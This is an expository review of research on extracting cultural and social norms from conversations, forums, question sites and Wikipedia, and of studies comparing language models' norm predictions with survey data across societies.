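A frame is a short description of the social situation. *Scalable Frame-based Construction of Sociocultural NormBases for Socially-Aware Dialogues* (2024) uses frames with six entries: norm category, formality, social distance, social relation, topic and location. For the samosa scene, the entries might include "informal", "friends", "elder-junior" and "home". The norm category is harder to fill in because none of the options (greetings, requests, apologies, persuasion and criticism) quite covers hospitality.

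The prompt includes the frame along with the dialogue, so GPT-3.5 can write a more specific norm, such as "An older host at home should keep offering food to a younger guest." In Bicchieri's terms, the frame helps specify S, the type of situation a rule applies to. Running this method twice on each of 6,433 Chinese dialogues produced 140,669 norms.

University students from China compared these norms with ones that NormSage extracted from the same dialogues, without knowing which method had produced each norm. On dialogues written by a language model, frames raised the average correctness rating from 3.84 to 4.06 and the insight rating from 3.30 to 3.84. Results on real dialogues were similar, even when GPT-3.5 predicted the frame. The improvement is useful but modest, and a language model still checks the norms.

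The norms from artificial dialogues were about as good as those from real ones. The researchers present this as an advantage, because artificial dialogues can cover situations for which they have no recordings. But we would also expect this result if the norms came mostly from the model's training and little from the dialogues.

Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Cultural Norm Base*, used no dialogue. They gave GPT-3.5 a culture and a set of social factors and asked it for norms. This makes it clear where the norms come from, but there is no conversation to check them against.

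### What replaced the GPT-3 tools

By 2026 much of the research had moved from extracting norms to using lists of them, or to testing whether models could learn norms during a conversation. *NormGenesis* (2025) reverses NormSage's approach by generating dialogues from norms, in English, Chinese and Korean. Native speakers or cultural experts validated the 120 norms for each language. A language model drafted the Korean norms from South Korean answers to the World Values Survey.

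*Cultural Compass* (Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to the grounding check. One judge model selects norms relevant to a user's request from an existing list instead of inventing them, and a second checks a chatbot's reply for violations. The method also separates norms between people, such as tipping a waiter, from norms for the chatbot's own conduct, such as not prying into someone's finances. When requests named no country, the judges found that 22% of replies from Gemini 2 Flash and 4% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet violated norms between people. Human experts have not yet validated these verdicts.

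Current models easily recognise familiar norms. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 short stories about norms such as queueing and not littering. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL typically answered more than 96% of questions correctly. But GPT-4o had written the stories, and the norms are so widely known that a model could name them without learning anything new.

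Unfamiliar norms are a better test of extraction. In one of Winiarek and colleagues' examples, a group of friends responds to bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. Eight models averaged 33.2% accuracy with an ordinary prompt and 46.1% when the prompt mentioned that a local norm might apply. With that hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.2% and Claude Fable 5 reached 81.6%, while GPT-5.5 barely improved. The test used only 38 chats, and Gemini 3.1 Pro also judged the responses. But the best models can evidently learn a norm from a conversation when told that one might apply, which the evidence for NormSage did not establish.

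Models still have default habits that can conflict with a group's norms. In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) placed models in group chats with opposing norms, so that a habit that fit one chat would break the norm in another. On average, six models complied 99.3% of the time when the group used informal address, but only 64.3% when it used formal address. After breaking a norm, they backed down 80.4% of the time when someone objected directly, but 61.4% when someone mocked them indirectly through parody.

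Individual users are a similar challenge because they don't all follow their culture's norms. *CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola et al., 2026) created 60 fictional users from six cultures and gave models 18 past conversations with each before asking a health question. The conversations showed which norms the user followed, such as deferring to elders. GPT-5.2 accommodated 3.5% of those norms without the conversations, 6.5% with them and 22.2% when the prompt stated the norms. The judge, also GPT-5.2, agreed with human annotators less than two-thirds of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. The gap between 6.5% and 22.2% suggests that the model missed many norms in the conversations, and it also seems to have often failed to apply norms stated in the prompt.

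Wynn and colleagues invented 48 arbitrary norms, such as replacing "because" with "brimble", so that models could not rely on prior knowledge. A newcomer model had to follow the group's norm, or the other models would not share their answers to exam questions. The newcomer mostly failed when it had only a record of earlier discussions. It did better when another model studied the group's messages and edited the newcomer's replies to match.

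The researchers then gave individual group members harmless habits that nobody enforced. The editing models copied these habits along with the real norm, and often kept doing so when the extra text used up words under a strict limit. In one case the norm was to include a particular symbol, but the model's written rule also required a second symbol and two words that were only personal habits. An extraction tool with the same fault could record serving samosas as a requirement of Indian etiquette because one host served them.

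## Extracting norms from forums, question sites and encyclopedias

A tool that extracts norms from conversations has to infer them from what people do. On forums, advice columns and question sites, people discuss conduct openly and often judge it, and encyclopedias state customs as facts. These sources leave less to guess, but each attracts particular subjects and writers. For example, people ask strangers online about conflicts, such as a quarrel at a wedding, but seldom about uneventful occasions, such as a dinner where the host offered food twice and the guests enjoyed themselves.

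### Rules of thumb from Reddit and advice columns

Social Chemistry 101, the 2020 collection that introduced the rule-of-thumb format, starts from 104,000 one-sentence situations. About 30,000 are titles from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Another 32,000 are titles from r/confessions, and 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby. The remaining 30,000 are less controversial situations, taken from sentences in short stories about everyday life.

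Forbes and colleagues collected norms from crowd workers rather than extracting them from these texts. Workers read each situation and wrote between one and five rules that it brought to mind, 292,000 in all. They saw only the title or sentence, not the full post or the readers' verdicts. For the headline "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home", one worker wrote a rule about admitting to breaking something, although the headline doesn't mention anything being broken. Of the 137 workers, 89% were white and 94% had spent at least ten years in the United States.

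Workers also labelled the rules with 12 attributes. The headline and rule in this entry are real, but the labels are examples picked from the options workers had.

| Attribute | Entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | "Pushy Party Guests Make Themselves Too Much at Home" |
| Rule of thumb | "You should respect other people's property." |
| Action | Respecting other people's property |
| Category | Social norm (not morality, advice or a plain fact) |
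| Moral foundation | Fairness/cheating |
| Who should heed the rule | The party guests |
| Who might take the action | The party guests |
| Are they taking it? | Probably not |
| Choice or experience | Choice |
| Judgement of the action | Expected |
| How many people agree with the rule | More than 90% |
| How many people agree with the judgement | More than 90% |
| Legality | Legal |
| Cultural pressure | Strong pressure for |

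The two agreement labels are workers' guesses about other people, so they record perceived norms. Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules to see how the guesses varied. Women and workers in more urban areas tended to expect more agreement, but the differences were small.

The collection also captures less disagreement than its source. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) reports that most situations with few rules had rules for only one side of the argument. The researchers supplied the missing side by reversing the judgement words in existing rules. This gives a program both sides to choose from, but a reversed rule isn't evidence that anyone holds that view.

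### Verdicts and votes

Other researchers have used the judgements of Reddit readers. Commenters on r/AmItheAsshole say whether the poster, the other party, both or neither behaved badly, or ask for more information. Researchers have often kept only the majority view or the most popular comment. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) keeps every verdict and gives each dilemma a consensus score from 0.5 (evenly split) to 1 (unanimous). If 60 of 100 commenters blame a host, keeping only the majority view would hide the other 40 verdicts.

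Such splits are common because the forum attracts hard cases. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes an earlier collection of 32,000 dilemmas and 625,000 judgements in which people were often divided. Who is judging also matters. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) links verdicts on the forum to bias between social groups.

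Votes can reveal norms that nobody states. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) took ten posts from each of five Reddit communities and compared the highest- and lowest-scoring comments on each post. Three people then worked out what each community seemed to prefer in wording, advice and formatting. Votes are a direct sign of approval, but readers may also vote a comment down because its facts are wrong.

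### Matching situations on a Chinese question site

Social Chemistry 101 covers only American norms. CH-Wang, Saakyan and colleagues compared some of its rules with norms from Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, in *Sociocultural Norm Similarities and Differences via Situational Alignment and Explainable Textual Entailment* (2023). Zhihu users ask, for example, what to do if a friend is cheating in an exam, and other users vote on the answers.

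The researchers first translated the American situations into Chinese and searched Zhihu for each one, saving the top 100 questions. They kept the most popular answer to each question, assuming that it reflects the most widely accepted view. This gave them answers to 508,681 questions.

Zhihu's search engine tended to return questions that mentioned the same people or things, even if the situation was different. The researchers therefore used XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to turn each situation and question into a vector that represents its meaning. They paired situations with questions one to one and kept pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.895. This left 3,069 pairs. In a sample of 100, about 80% were correct matches.

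GPT-3 then extracted rules from the Chinese answers, guided by two examples the researchers wrote by hand. One Zhihu user asked how to respond politely to news of a death in someone's family. The answer recommended offering condolences, patting the person's shoulder and reminding them to look after their health. Each suggestion is easy to turn into a rule, such as "it is appropriate to pat someone on the back to show your sympathy".

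In the last automatic step, GPT-3 took an American norm, picked the most relevant Chinese norm for the matched situation, decided how the two were related and explained its decision. Three people with at least ten years' experience of both cultures checked and corrected the results. They found that GPT-3 had invented only about 5% of the norms, probably because the answers give explicit advice. It was much worse at comparing norms. The checkers changed 38.1% of the relations, so GPT-3 was right about 62% of the time, compared with 51% for always answering "no relation".

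Like Forbes and colleagues, CH-Wang and colleagues call their norms descriptive, although most of them are injunctive.

### Does one norm support another?

The finished dataset contains 3,069 pairs of norms, each with an explanation. It uses 1,173 different American rules and 2,273 Chinese ones. Each pair has one of three labels, which come from a standard NLP task called textual entailment:

| Relation | Meaning here | American norm | Chinese norm | Pairs |
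|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Similar attitudes to the action | Be proud of people, not jealous of them | It is not appropriate to be jealous of your best friend | 1,059 (35%) |
| Contradiction | Opposite attitudes | It is wrong to be a tattle-tale | It is not wrong to report a cheating student to the teacher | 432 (14%) |
| No relation | The Chinese norm has no bearing on the situation | – | – | 1,578 (51%) |

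Of the related pairs, 29% are labeled contradictions, though the term is used more loosely than in logic. In one of the researchers' examples, the American rule is to attend a friend's wedding, and the Chinese rule is that a friend will understand if you can't. Many people in either country would accept both rules.

The researchers then tested whether models could label a pair and explain the label. Both scores in the table are macro F1 scores out of 100. The second counts a correct label only if the model's explanation also scored at least 60 out of 100 on an automatic measure of similarity to the human-checked explanation.

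| Model | Label only | Label and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, given ten examples | 25.9 | 7.1 |
| T5, trained on general entailment | 33.5 | 1.1 |
| T5, trained on the norm pairs | 54.5 | 43.1 |

Training on about 2,000 norm pairs helped much more than training on 549,000 general examples. The second column probably exaggerates the difference, because the model trained on norm pairs had also learned how the reference explanations are worded. But people who compared 50 explanations of correct labels also preferred that model's version 73% of the time, against 11% for the model trained on general examples. These models were small even in 2023, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

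### Why match situations first?

Comparing two lists of norms that cover different situations can make the norms seem to differ when only the subjects do. For example, a Chinese list with more rules about family might favour deference more often, even if people in both countries held the same views about each kind of situation. Comparing rules about the same kind of situation, such as a family quarrel, removes this false difference.

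Other differences remain after matching. The American rules came from crowd workers who wrote them as if teaching a child. The Chinese rules came from popular answers written for adults on Zhihu, where over 80% of users have a degree and moderators must follow Chinese censorship rules. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), which compares 847 Reddit dilemmas with 1,048 adapted from a Chinese test, warns that differences between the two sets may reflect their sources as well as their cultures.

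The search also began with American situations, so it could not find situations that matter in China but seldom come up on Reddit. Only about 3% of the American situations had a match.

Disagreement within each country is harder to deal with. Plenty of Americans think it is right to report a cheat, so a different American rule could have turned that contradiction into an agreement. CH-Wang and colleagues accept that their checkers could not rule this out. A useful control would pair American rules about the same situation and count the contradictions. If 25% of related American pairs were contradictions, the 29% between countries would be much less striking.

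The researchers also found that contradictions were more common in situations about separation, family discord and lost family ties, a pattern they connect to the importance of family in Chinese society. But the correlations were only 0.06 to 0.07, so the topic of a situation explains less than 1% of the variation.

### Culture shock on TikTok and Reddit

Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CultureBank*, collected what people write when another culture surprises them. They started with 720,000 English comments on TikTok videos tagged "culturaldifference" or "cultureshock". Their method had five steps:

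1. A small classifier discarded comments that were not about culture, leaving about 400,000. It was right 79% of the time in a test.
2. The language model Llama 2 sorted each remaining comment into fields, including the cultural group, the setting, who does what to whom, and why. It filled in 82% of the fields correctly.
3. A clustering program grouped similar records, such as "Japanese do not tip service staff" and "In Japan, people do not give tips". The researchers dropped groups with fewer than five records.
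4. Another language model, Mixtral, summarised each group as one entry.
5. The researchers calculated a level of agreement for each entry and removed offensive content and personal information.

This left 11,754 entries. A similar process on Reddit produced 11,236 more. One entry records that Norwegians eat sweets only on Saturdays, with an agreement level of 0.8.

To calculate the level, the extraction model gives each record *i* a score *aᵢ* of 0 or 1, and the researchers take the average over the *n* records in the group:

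agreement = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *aₙ*) ÷ *n*

Negative statements can be rewritten as positive ones with the score reversed, so that opposite claims end up in the same group. For example, "Japanese people do not tip" with a score of 1 becomes "Japanese people tip" with a score of 0. If five comments say that Japanese people don't tip and one says that they do, the agreement with "Japanese people tip" is 1 ÷ 6, or 0.2 after rounding.

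A level of agreement improves on a bare rule, but it's easy to misread. It is a share of comments, not of Norwegians, and many of the comments may come from visitors. In a group of five, one comment changes the level by 0.2. The meaning of the score is also unclear. Shi and colleagues describe it as whether a comment agrees with the recorded practice, but their prompt asked the model for "1 = norm; 0 = taboo". Someone who writes that tipping is rare in Australia isn't calling it taboo, so the Australian tipping entry's level of 0.5 could mean several things.

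Four annotators could find related information online for 93% of a sample of TikTok entries, but this doesn't show that the entries are true. Many entries also aren't norms, such as one recording that Americans say both "chickpeas" and "garbanzo beans". Only 13% of the TikTok entries and 6% of the Reddit entries fall under social norms and etiquette.

The hashtags favor posts about surprising things, which Shi and colleagues warn could reinforce stereotypes. They also help uncover unspoken rules, because a visitor may well post about one that locals take for granted.

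### Customs in Wikipedia

Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *No Culture Left Behind*, looked for statements that many people had already checked. Their dataset, CultureAtlas, comes from Wikipedia pages on subjects such as holidays, dining etiquette and marriage in each country. They followed links from these pages up to two pages away and added pages translated from the main local language.

A language model discarded sentences about particular events and kept general ones. Further processing replaced unclear pronouns and added missing context so that each sentence made sense on its own. Of 907,000 sentences, 127,000 contained general cultural knowledge, and 21,000 were relevant to breaking a norm. The model also recorded the region, ethnic group, religion, age, gender, marital status and occupation that each norm applied to. A list organised by country would lose most of these conditions.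 According to one sentence, for example, married people in southern China typically give red envelopes at New Year to unmarried people, mostly children.

The researchers also needed false norms to test models with. They asked a language model to invent some, had GPT-4 remove the absurd ones, and searched the web to check that nothing supported the rest. Human judges passed 93% of the true norms and 92% of the false ones, but they saw only ten samples from each stage.

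A norm can be true even if it lacks support online. For example, the statement that Indians commonly mix rice with chutney is supposedly false, but the practice is ordinary in parts of southern India. Some of the true statements, such as that Shanghainese pronouns don't distinguish gender, are not norms.

Wikipedia's editors argue over a page until most of them accept the wording. Fung and colleagues count this as a strength because it removes controversy, but it can also hide disagreement about norms. Shi and colleagues add that formal sources miss everyday practice. Wikipedia is therefore a better source on the custom of giving envelopes at New Year than on whether a host should offer food again.

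### Resources from 2025 and 2026

These collections relied on models that are now out of date, but researchers still use their basic methods. *CultureMine* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture in NLP, up to the end of 2025, and found two common ways to build a dataset. In one, people write or check items based on books, websites and other cultural sources. In the other, a language model generates or restructures the material, often with human checks, as in the Zhihu study. Researchers used convenient stand-ins for culture, such as country or language, more often than theories and surveys from social science.

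Chakraborty and colleagues also found that researchers rarely reuse one another's methods for generating data. However, researchers do reuse finished norms. *CRISP* (2026) combines 1,629 norms from three existing collections, CulturalBench, FORK and NormAd. Two of these collections contain quiz questions, so a language model first turned each question and its correct answer into a norm. *NormViz* (2026), which tests models on images from 16 countries, also draws on CulturalBench and NormAd. A mistake in either collection could appear in both newer tests, so a model's good results on both would not be independent evidence.

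*CultureForest* (2026) draws its norms from Cultural Atlas, an expert-checked website unrelated to CultureAtlas. It has 5,378 questions covering 53 countries and regions, each based on three norms. It also records how strict a norm is, that is, whether breaking it is ever acceptable. For example, the norm that Muslims avoid pork is strict, but using a fork in a Chinese steakhouse is sometimes acceptable.

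Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the best of four actions 96% of the time. When it had to judge each action separately, it got all four right only 51% of the time. The researchers conclude that models are better at comparing options than at judging one alone. Stricter scoring explains part of the drop, because a model that judged each action correctly 84% of the time would get all four right about half the time if its errors were independent.

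Other researchers have tried to get closer to local judgements. *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?* (2025) introduces UniMoral, which includes dilemmas based on five Reddit communities. According to *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), UniMoral's judgements were made separately in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. For *Histoires Morales* (2025), four French annotators reviewed 500 norms from a translated dataset and found that 98% suited France. This is reassuring, but the norms may just have been general enough to suit almost any country.

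*Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports that models performed poorly at identifying cultural features in ethnographies, which seem a natural source of norms because anthropologists use them to describe a society at length. The researchers used fairly simple prompts and say that detailed instructions with examples might help.

In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models directly for cultural knowledge about five countries instead of extracting it from texts. The results were better in English, even for cultures where people mainly speak Chinese, Indonesian or Arabic. Like the norms that Pham and colleagues requested from GPT-3.5, the models' claims can't be checked against a source text.

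### How the sources compare

| Source | Who writes | Stated or implied? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations and scripts | Speakers or scriptwriters | Mostly implied | The model adds a norm that the dialogue doesn't support |
| Titles and headlines (Social Chemistry 101) | Posters and editors give the situation, American crowd workers the rule | Implied by the situation, then stated by the worker | The worker guesses missing details |
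| Forum verdicts | Forum readers | The verdict is stated, the rule often implied | A narrow majority looks like a settled norm |
| Zhihu answers | Mostly educated Chinese users | Usually stated as advice | One popular answer stands for a whole country |
| Culture-shock comments (CultureBank) | English-language commenters, including visitors | Often stated as an observation | A surprising habit passes for a norm |
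| Wikipedia (CultureAtlas) | Volunteer editors | Stated as fact | A formal custom or plain fact passes for an everyday norm |
| Expert guides (Cultural Atlas) | Community contributors and expert reviewers | Stated | One rule hides variation within a country |
| Ethnographies | Anthropologists | Often implied in long descriptions | The model misreads the context |

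## How norms drawn from text compare with what people report

A norm that a model draws from text may not be one that people in the group hold. Researchers can check by asking members of the group to write down norms or rate how appropriate an action is, then comparing their answers with the model's. In these comparisons, models are usually good at judging what is acceptable in general but much worse at judging how one society differs from another.

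### Rules from the same film plots

In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025) gave people and GPT-4o the same film plot summaries from English Wikipedia and asked both for rules of thumb. They used 20 summaries each for films from China, India, Iran and the United States.

The study had 88 human writers, who had each lived in the relevant country for at least five of the previous 15 years. Three people read each plot and wrote three to five rules they thought their culture would accept. GPT-4o wrote two sets of rules for each plot, one with no culture mentioned and one in the role of someone from the film's country.

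Another 56 people from the four countries rated the rules. They scored each rule from 1 to 5 for accuracy (how well it represents a norm in their country) and for culture-specificity (how far it is unique to that country). They also said whether it reinforced a stereotype. One rule for India was "It is mandatory to offer guests tea or coffee." Four of its five raters gave it 5 for accuracy and one gave it 2, while all five called it a stereotype.

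GPT-4o's rules were about as accurate as people's. Its average scores were the same as people's for India and Iran, 0.1 points higher for the United States and 0.2 points lower for China. Its rules were less culture-specific, but only by about 0.17 points, and people's rules were not very specific either. Naming the culture in the prompt made no significant difference, perhaps because the plots already contained local names and customs.

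A generic rule can score well on the accuracy question because being true everywhere doesn't lower its score. "It is rude to curse at people", an example from GPT-4o's prompt, would probably be rated accurate in all four countries. A model with no information about India could write such rules for every Indian film and still score well. The invented scores below show how raters in all four countries might judge two rules.

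| Rule | India | China | Iran | United States | India minus average of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is kind to welcome guests | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| It is polite to offer food again when a guest declines | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

The first rule is more accurate for India, but only the second would help a model advise an Indian host differently from an American one. In the actual study, people rated only rules for their own country, so the specificity scores depend on what they believed about other countries. The Chinese, Indian and Iranian participants all lived in English-speaking countries, mostly the United States, and may judge differently from people in their home countries.

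### Stereotypes that reappeared

Raters called rules from people stereotypes about 11 percentage points more often than rules from GPT-4o. This may be because people are less careful when describing their own group, and because OpenAI trained GPT-4o to avoid offensive text. Raters were also more likely to call a rule a stereotype when it seemed culture-specific rather than generic (a correlation of 0.46).

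Liu and colleagues then had GPT-4o predict how accurate people from each country would find 338 rules. Raters had often called most of these rules stereotypes. GPT-4o mostly predicted that Chinese people would disagree with "It is bad to work all of the time", but the Chinese raters moderately agreed. It also predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that their society discourages young bachelors from living alone, but the Iranian raters were divided.

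A model can therefore avoid a stereotype when writing rules and still rely on it when predicting opinions. The paper illustrates this with four rules but gives no overall error rate, so it is unclear how often this happens. GPT-4o was right about one of the four rules. It predicted that Indians would strongly agree that marrying within one's religion is commendable, and the Indian raters did agree, even though they considered the rule a stereotype.

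### Predicting norms within the United States

Numerical ratings allow a more precise comparison. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview. They used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models had to estimate each scenario's average rating.

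GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in the averages and were closer to them than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each did better than at least 96% of participants.

However, the participants were giving their own opinions, not estimating the average. Someone who doesn't mind swearing in a bar, but knows that others do, would count as inaccurate. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026) removes this problem by asking 320 people to estimate the same averages. Six models still clearly outperformed the average person. Averaging improved people's estimates a great deal but the models' only a little, because people made different errors while the models tended to make the same ones. Combining estimates from people and models worked best.

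Some of the shared errors may come from misreading the scene. GPT-4.5 estimated 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, while Americans gave it 7.7. The low estimate may reflect a reading in which the person is alone. GPT-4.5 also gave reading in church 2.7, while people gave it 6.4, perhaps because they were thinking of Bibles and hymn books.

### The same kind of question in 90 societies

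A model may know American norms well without being able to tell them apart from Indian ones. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tests this using the Global Study of Everyday Norms, a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies from *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025). The survey covers 150 scenarios, made up of 15 behaviours in 10 situations, each rated on a six-point scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

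GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating for every scenario in every society. The prompt gave them no text to extract norms from, so they relied on what they had learned in training.

The researchers used two measures for each scenario. The first compares how widely the estimates and the survey averages vary across societies, using the standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread:

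spread ratio = SD of the model's estimates ÷ SD of the survey averages

A ratio below 1 means that the model makes societies look too similar. The second measure is the correlation *r* across societies, which shows whether the model knows which societies are stricter. If *mᵢ* is the model's estimate for society *i*, *sᵢ* is the survey average, and *m̄* and *s̄* are their means over all societies, then:

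*r* = Σ(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)(*sᵢ* − *s̄*) ÷ √[Σ(*mᵢ* − *m̄*)² × Σ(*sᵢ* − *s̄*)²]

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In this invented example, two models estimate how people in four societies rate kissing in a park.

| | A | B | C | D | Spread ratio | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | – | – |
| Model 1 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |

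Model 1 ranks the societies correctly but estimates the differences between them at a fifth of their real size. Model 2 gets the size of the differences right, but its estimates don't help distinguish strict societies from permissive ones.

The real models did poorly on both measures. The table gives averages over the 150 scenarios. The last column shows how well each model's estimates match the survey across scenarios within a society.

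| Model | Spread ratio | *r* across societies | *r* within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

The figures in the last column can be high while those beside them are low because societies mostly agree about which scenarios are worse than others, as the 2025 survey by Eriksson and colleagues found. A model could therefore give every society the same ratings and still match each one fairly well, just as a generic rule can be accurate for every country. Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average error within societies but the lowest correlation across them.

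The models' weak correlations are a more serious problem than their low spread ratios. To minimise squared error, a forecaster should make the spread ratio equal to the correlation. For example, a forecaster who has no idea which societies are stricter should give them all the same estimate, which would make the ratio 0. The models' spread ratios averaged about 0.47 and their correlations about 0.27, so their estimates exaggerated the differences between societies more than such weak correlations justified.

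### Kissing, flirting and reading the newspaper

The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The other models showed a similar pattern.

The survey had also asked people whether someone who disapproved of each behaviour would mainly object that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or lacking in sense. The more often people chose "vulgar" for a behaviour, the better the models predicted differences between societies. Eriksson and colleagues first noticed this link in GPT-5's results, then registered it as a prediction and confirmed it in the other three models. However, they had only 15 behaviours to compare.

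Errors within societies were also smaller in more developed countries. These countries' norms tended to be closer to the world average, and their ratings varied more from one scenario to another. Most of the link with development disappeared once the researchers accounted for these two features, so the smaller errors may not mean that the models know those countries better.

The survey used convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit), and most participants were students. This could partly explain the weak correlations, but asking GPT-5 specifically about university students hardly helped. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.30 with the students' ratings, compared with 0.28 for its general estimates. Random noise in the survey doesn't explain much either, since a perfect predictor would still have reached a correlation of about 0.90. However, the averages don't show disagreement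 within each society.

### Asking in the local language

The main test was in English, so Eriksson and colleagues repeated 30 scenarios for 16 societies in the language of the local survey. The average correlations rose by 0.04 to 0.12. The spread ratios also rose, from 0.41 to 0.82 for Claude Opus 4.6.

A wider spread can reflect the language a model answers in rather than better knowledge. If a model gave higher ratings whenever it answered in Portuguese and lower ones in Turkish, its estimates for Brazil and Turkey would move apart even if the two countries' norms were identical. To separate the effect of language from that of country, the researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in each of the four countries' languages.

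They also measured how much of the real difference between countries each model recovered. A score of 1 means the model's estimates differ between countries in the same direction and by the same amount as the survey averages. The table compares English with each country's own language.

| Model | Spread ratio, English | Spread ratio, own language | Difference recovered, English | Difference recovered, own language |
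|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Claude Opus 4.6's spread almost doubled, but the model recovered hardly any more of the real difference. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved somewhat, but with only four countries the changes are within the margin of error.

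The comparison between Algeria and Saudi Arabia was cleaner because people in both countries had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, in either English or Arabic.

### When the prompt names no society

Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models for ratings without naming a society. For three of the four models, these default ratings were closest to the model's own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second.

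The survey doesn't support the conclusion that the models default to American norms. When the researchers ranked all 90 societies by how closely their actual ratings matched a model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The default is therefore closer to the model's picture of America than to what Americans reported.

Liu and colleagues found something similar with GPT-4o. When it rated a sample of the film rules with no culture specified, its answers were closest to those it gave as an American (Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.12) and furthest from those it gave as a Chinese person (0.33). This also compares the model with itself, so it can't show that the default matches real Americans' views.

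### Advice on Danish radio

In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary advice instead of ratings from −2.5 to 2.5, which people rarely want when they ask a chatbot for help. They collected 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. In one dilemma, a man's wife hardly ever takes off her headphones, even when the family is sitting together, and he wonders whether he can ask her to.

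Each model received the dilemma in Danish and answered freely. Language models then listed the actions that the panel and the model had recommended or advised against, and matched the actions that meant the same thing. If *A* is the number of matches on which both sides took the same position, and *C* is the number on which they took opposite ones, the two scores are:

stated agreement = *A* ÷ (actions on the panel's list + actions on the model's list)

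explicit agreement = *A* ÷ (*A* + *C*)

Suppose the panel mentions five actions and the model mentions seven. Both recommend three of the same actions and they disagree about one other. Stated agreement is 3 ÷ (5 + 7) = 0.25, explicit agreement is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, and the average is 0.50. The average is hard to interpret because it can't normally reach 1. Two identical lists of five actions would score 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5 for stated agreement and 1 for explicit agreement, for an average of 0.75.

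| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.568 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.522 |
| GPT-5 | 0.521 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.516 |
| Odin Large | 0.484 |

Mistral Small scored best, and Odin Large, which comes from a Danish company, scored worst. Each extra suggestion that the panel didn't make lowers stated agreement, so the score favours short answers and doesn't show that Mistral Small knows Danish norms best. Kostiuk and colleagues note that Mistral Small wrote shorter, more general recommendations, while larger models often wrote long, detailed lists.

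The scores also don't measure how much of the agreement is specifically Danish. Advising the husband to talk to his wife about the headphones would make sense in many countries. The study lacks a baseline, which a second Danish panel and a panel from another country could provide by answering the same dilemmas.

The panel is an imperfect standard too. The guests are often celebrities or politicians speaking in public, so they may avoid unpopular opinions, and the producers may choose dilemmas for their entertainment value. Gemma did the matching even though it was also one of the models being scored. Human checkers found errors in only 4.2% of a sample of matches, but nobody compared the final scores with people's judgements of the advice.

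### Why text might mislead

Reporting bias, the tendency to write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone takes for granted, may be one reason models that predict American norms so well are so poor at predicting differences between societies. Suppose hosts in a city offer food again at 900 of 1,000 dinners. If guests write about 1% of those dinners but 30% of the others, there will be 9 accounts of hosts who offered again and 30 of hosts who didn't. A model that only counted cases would predict that hosts there usually don't offer again.

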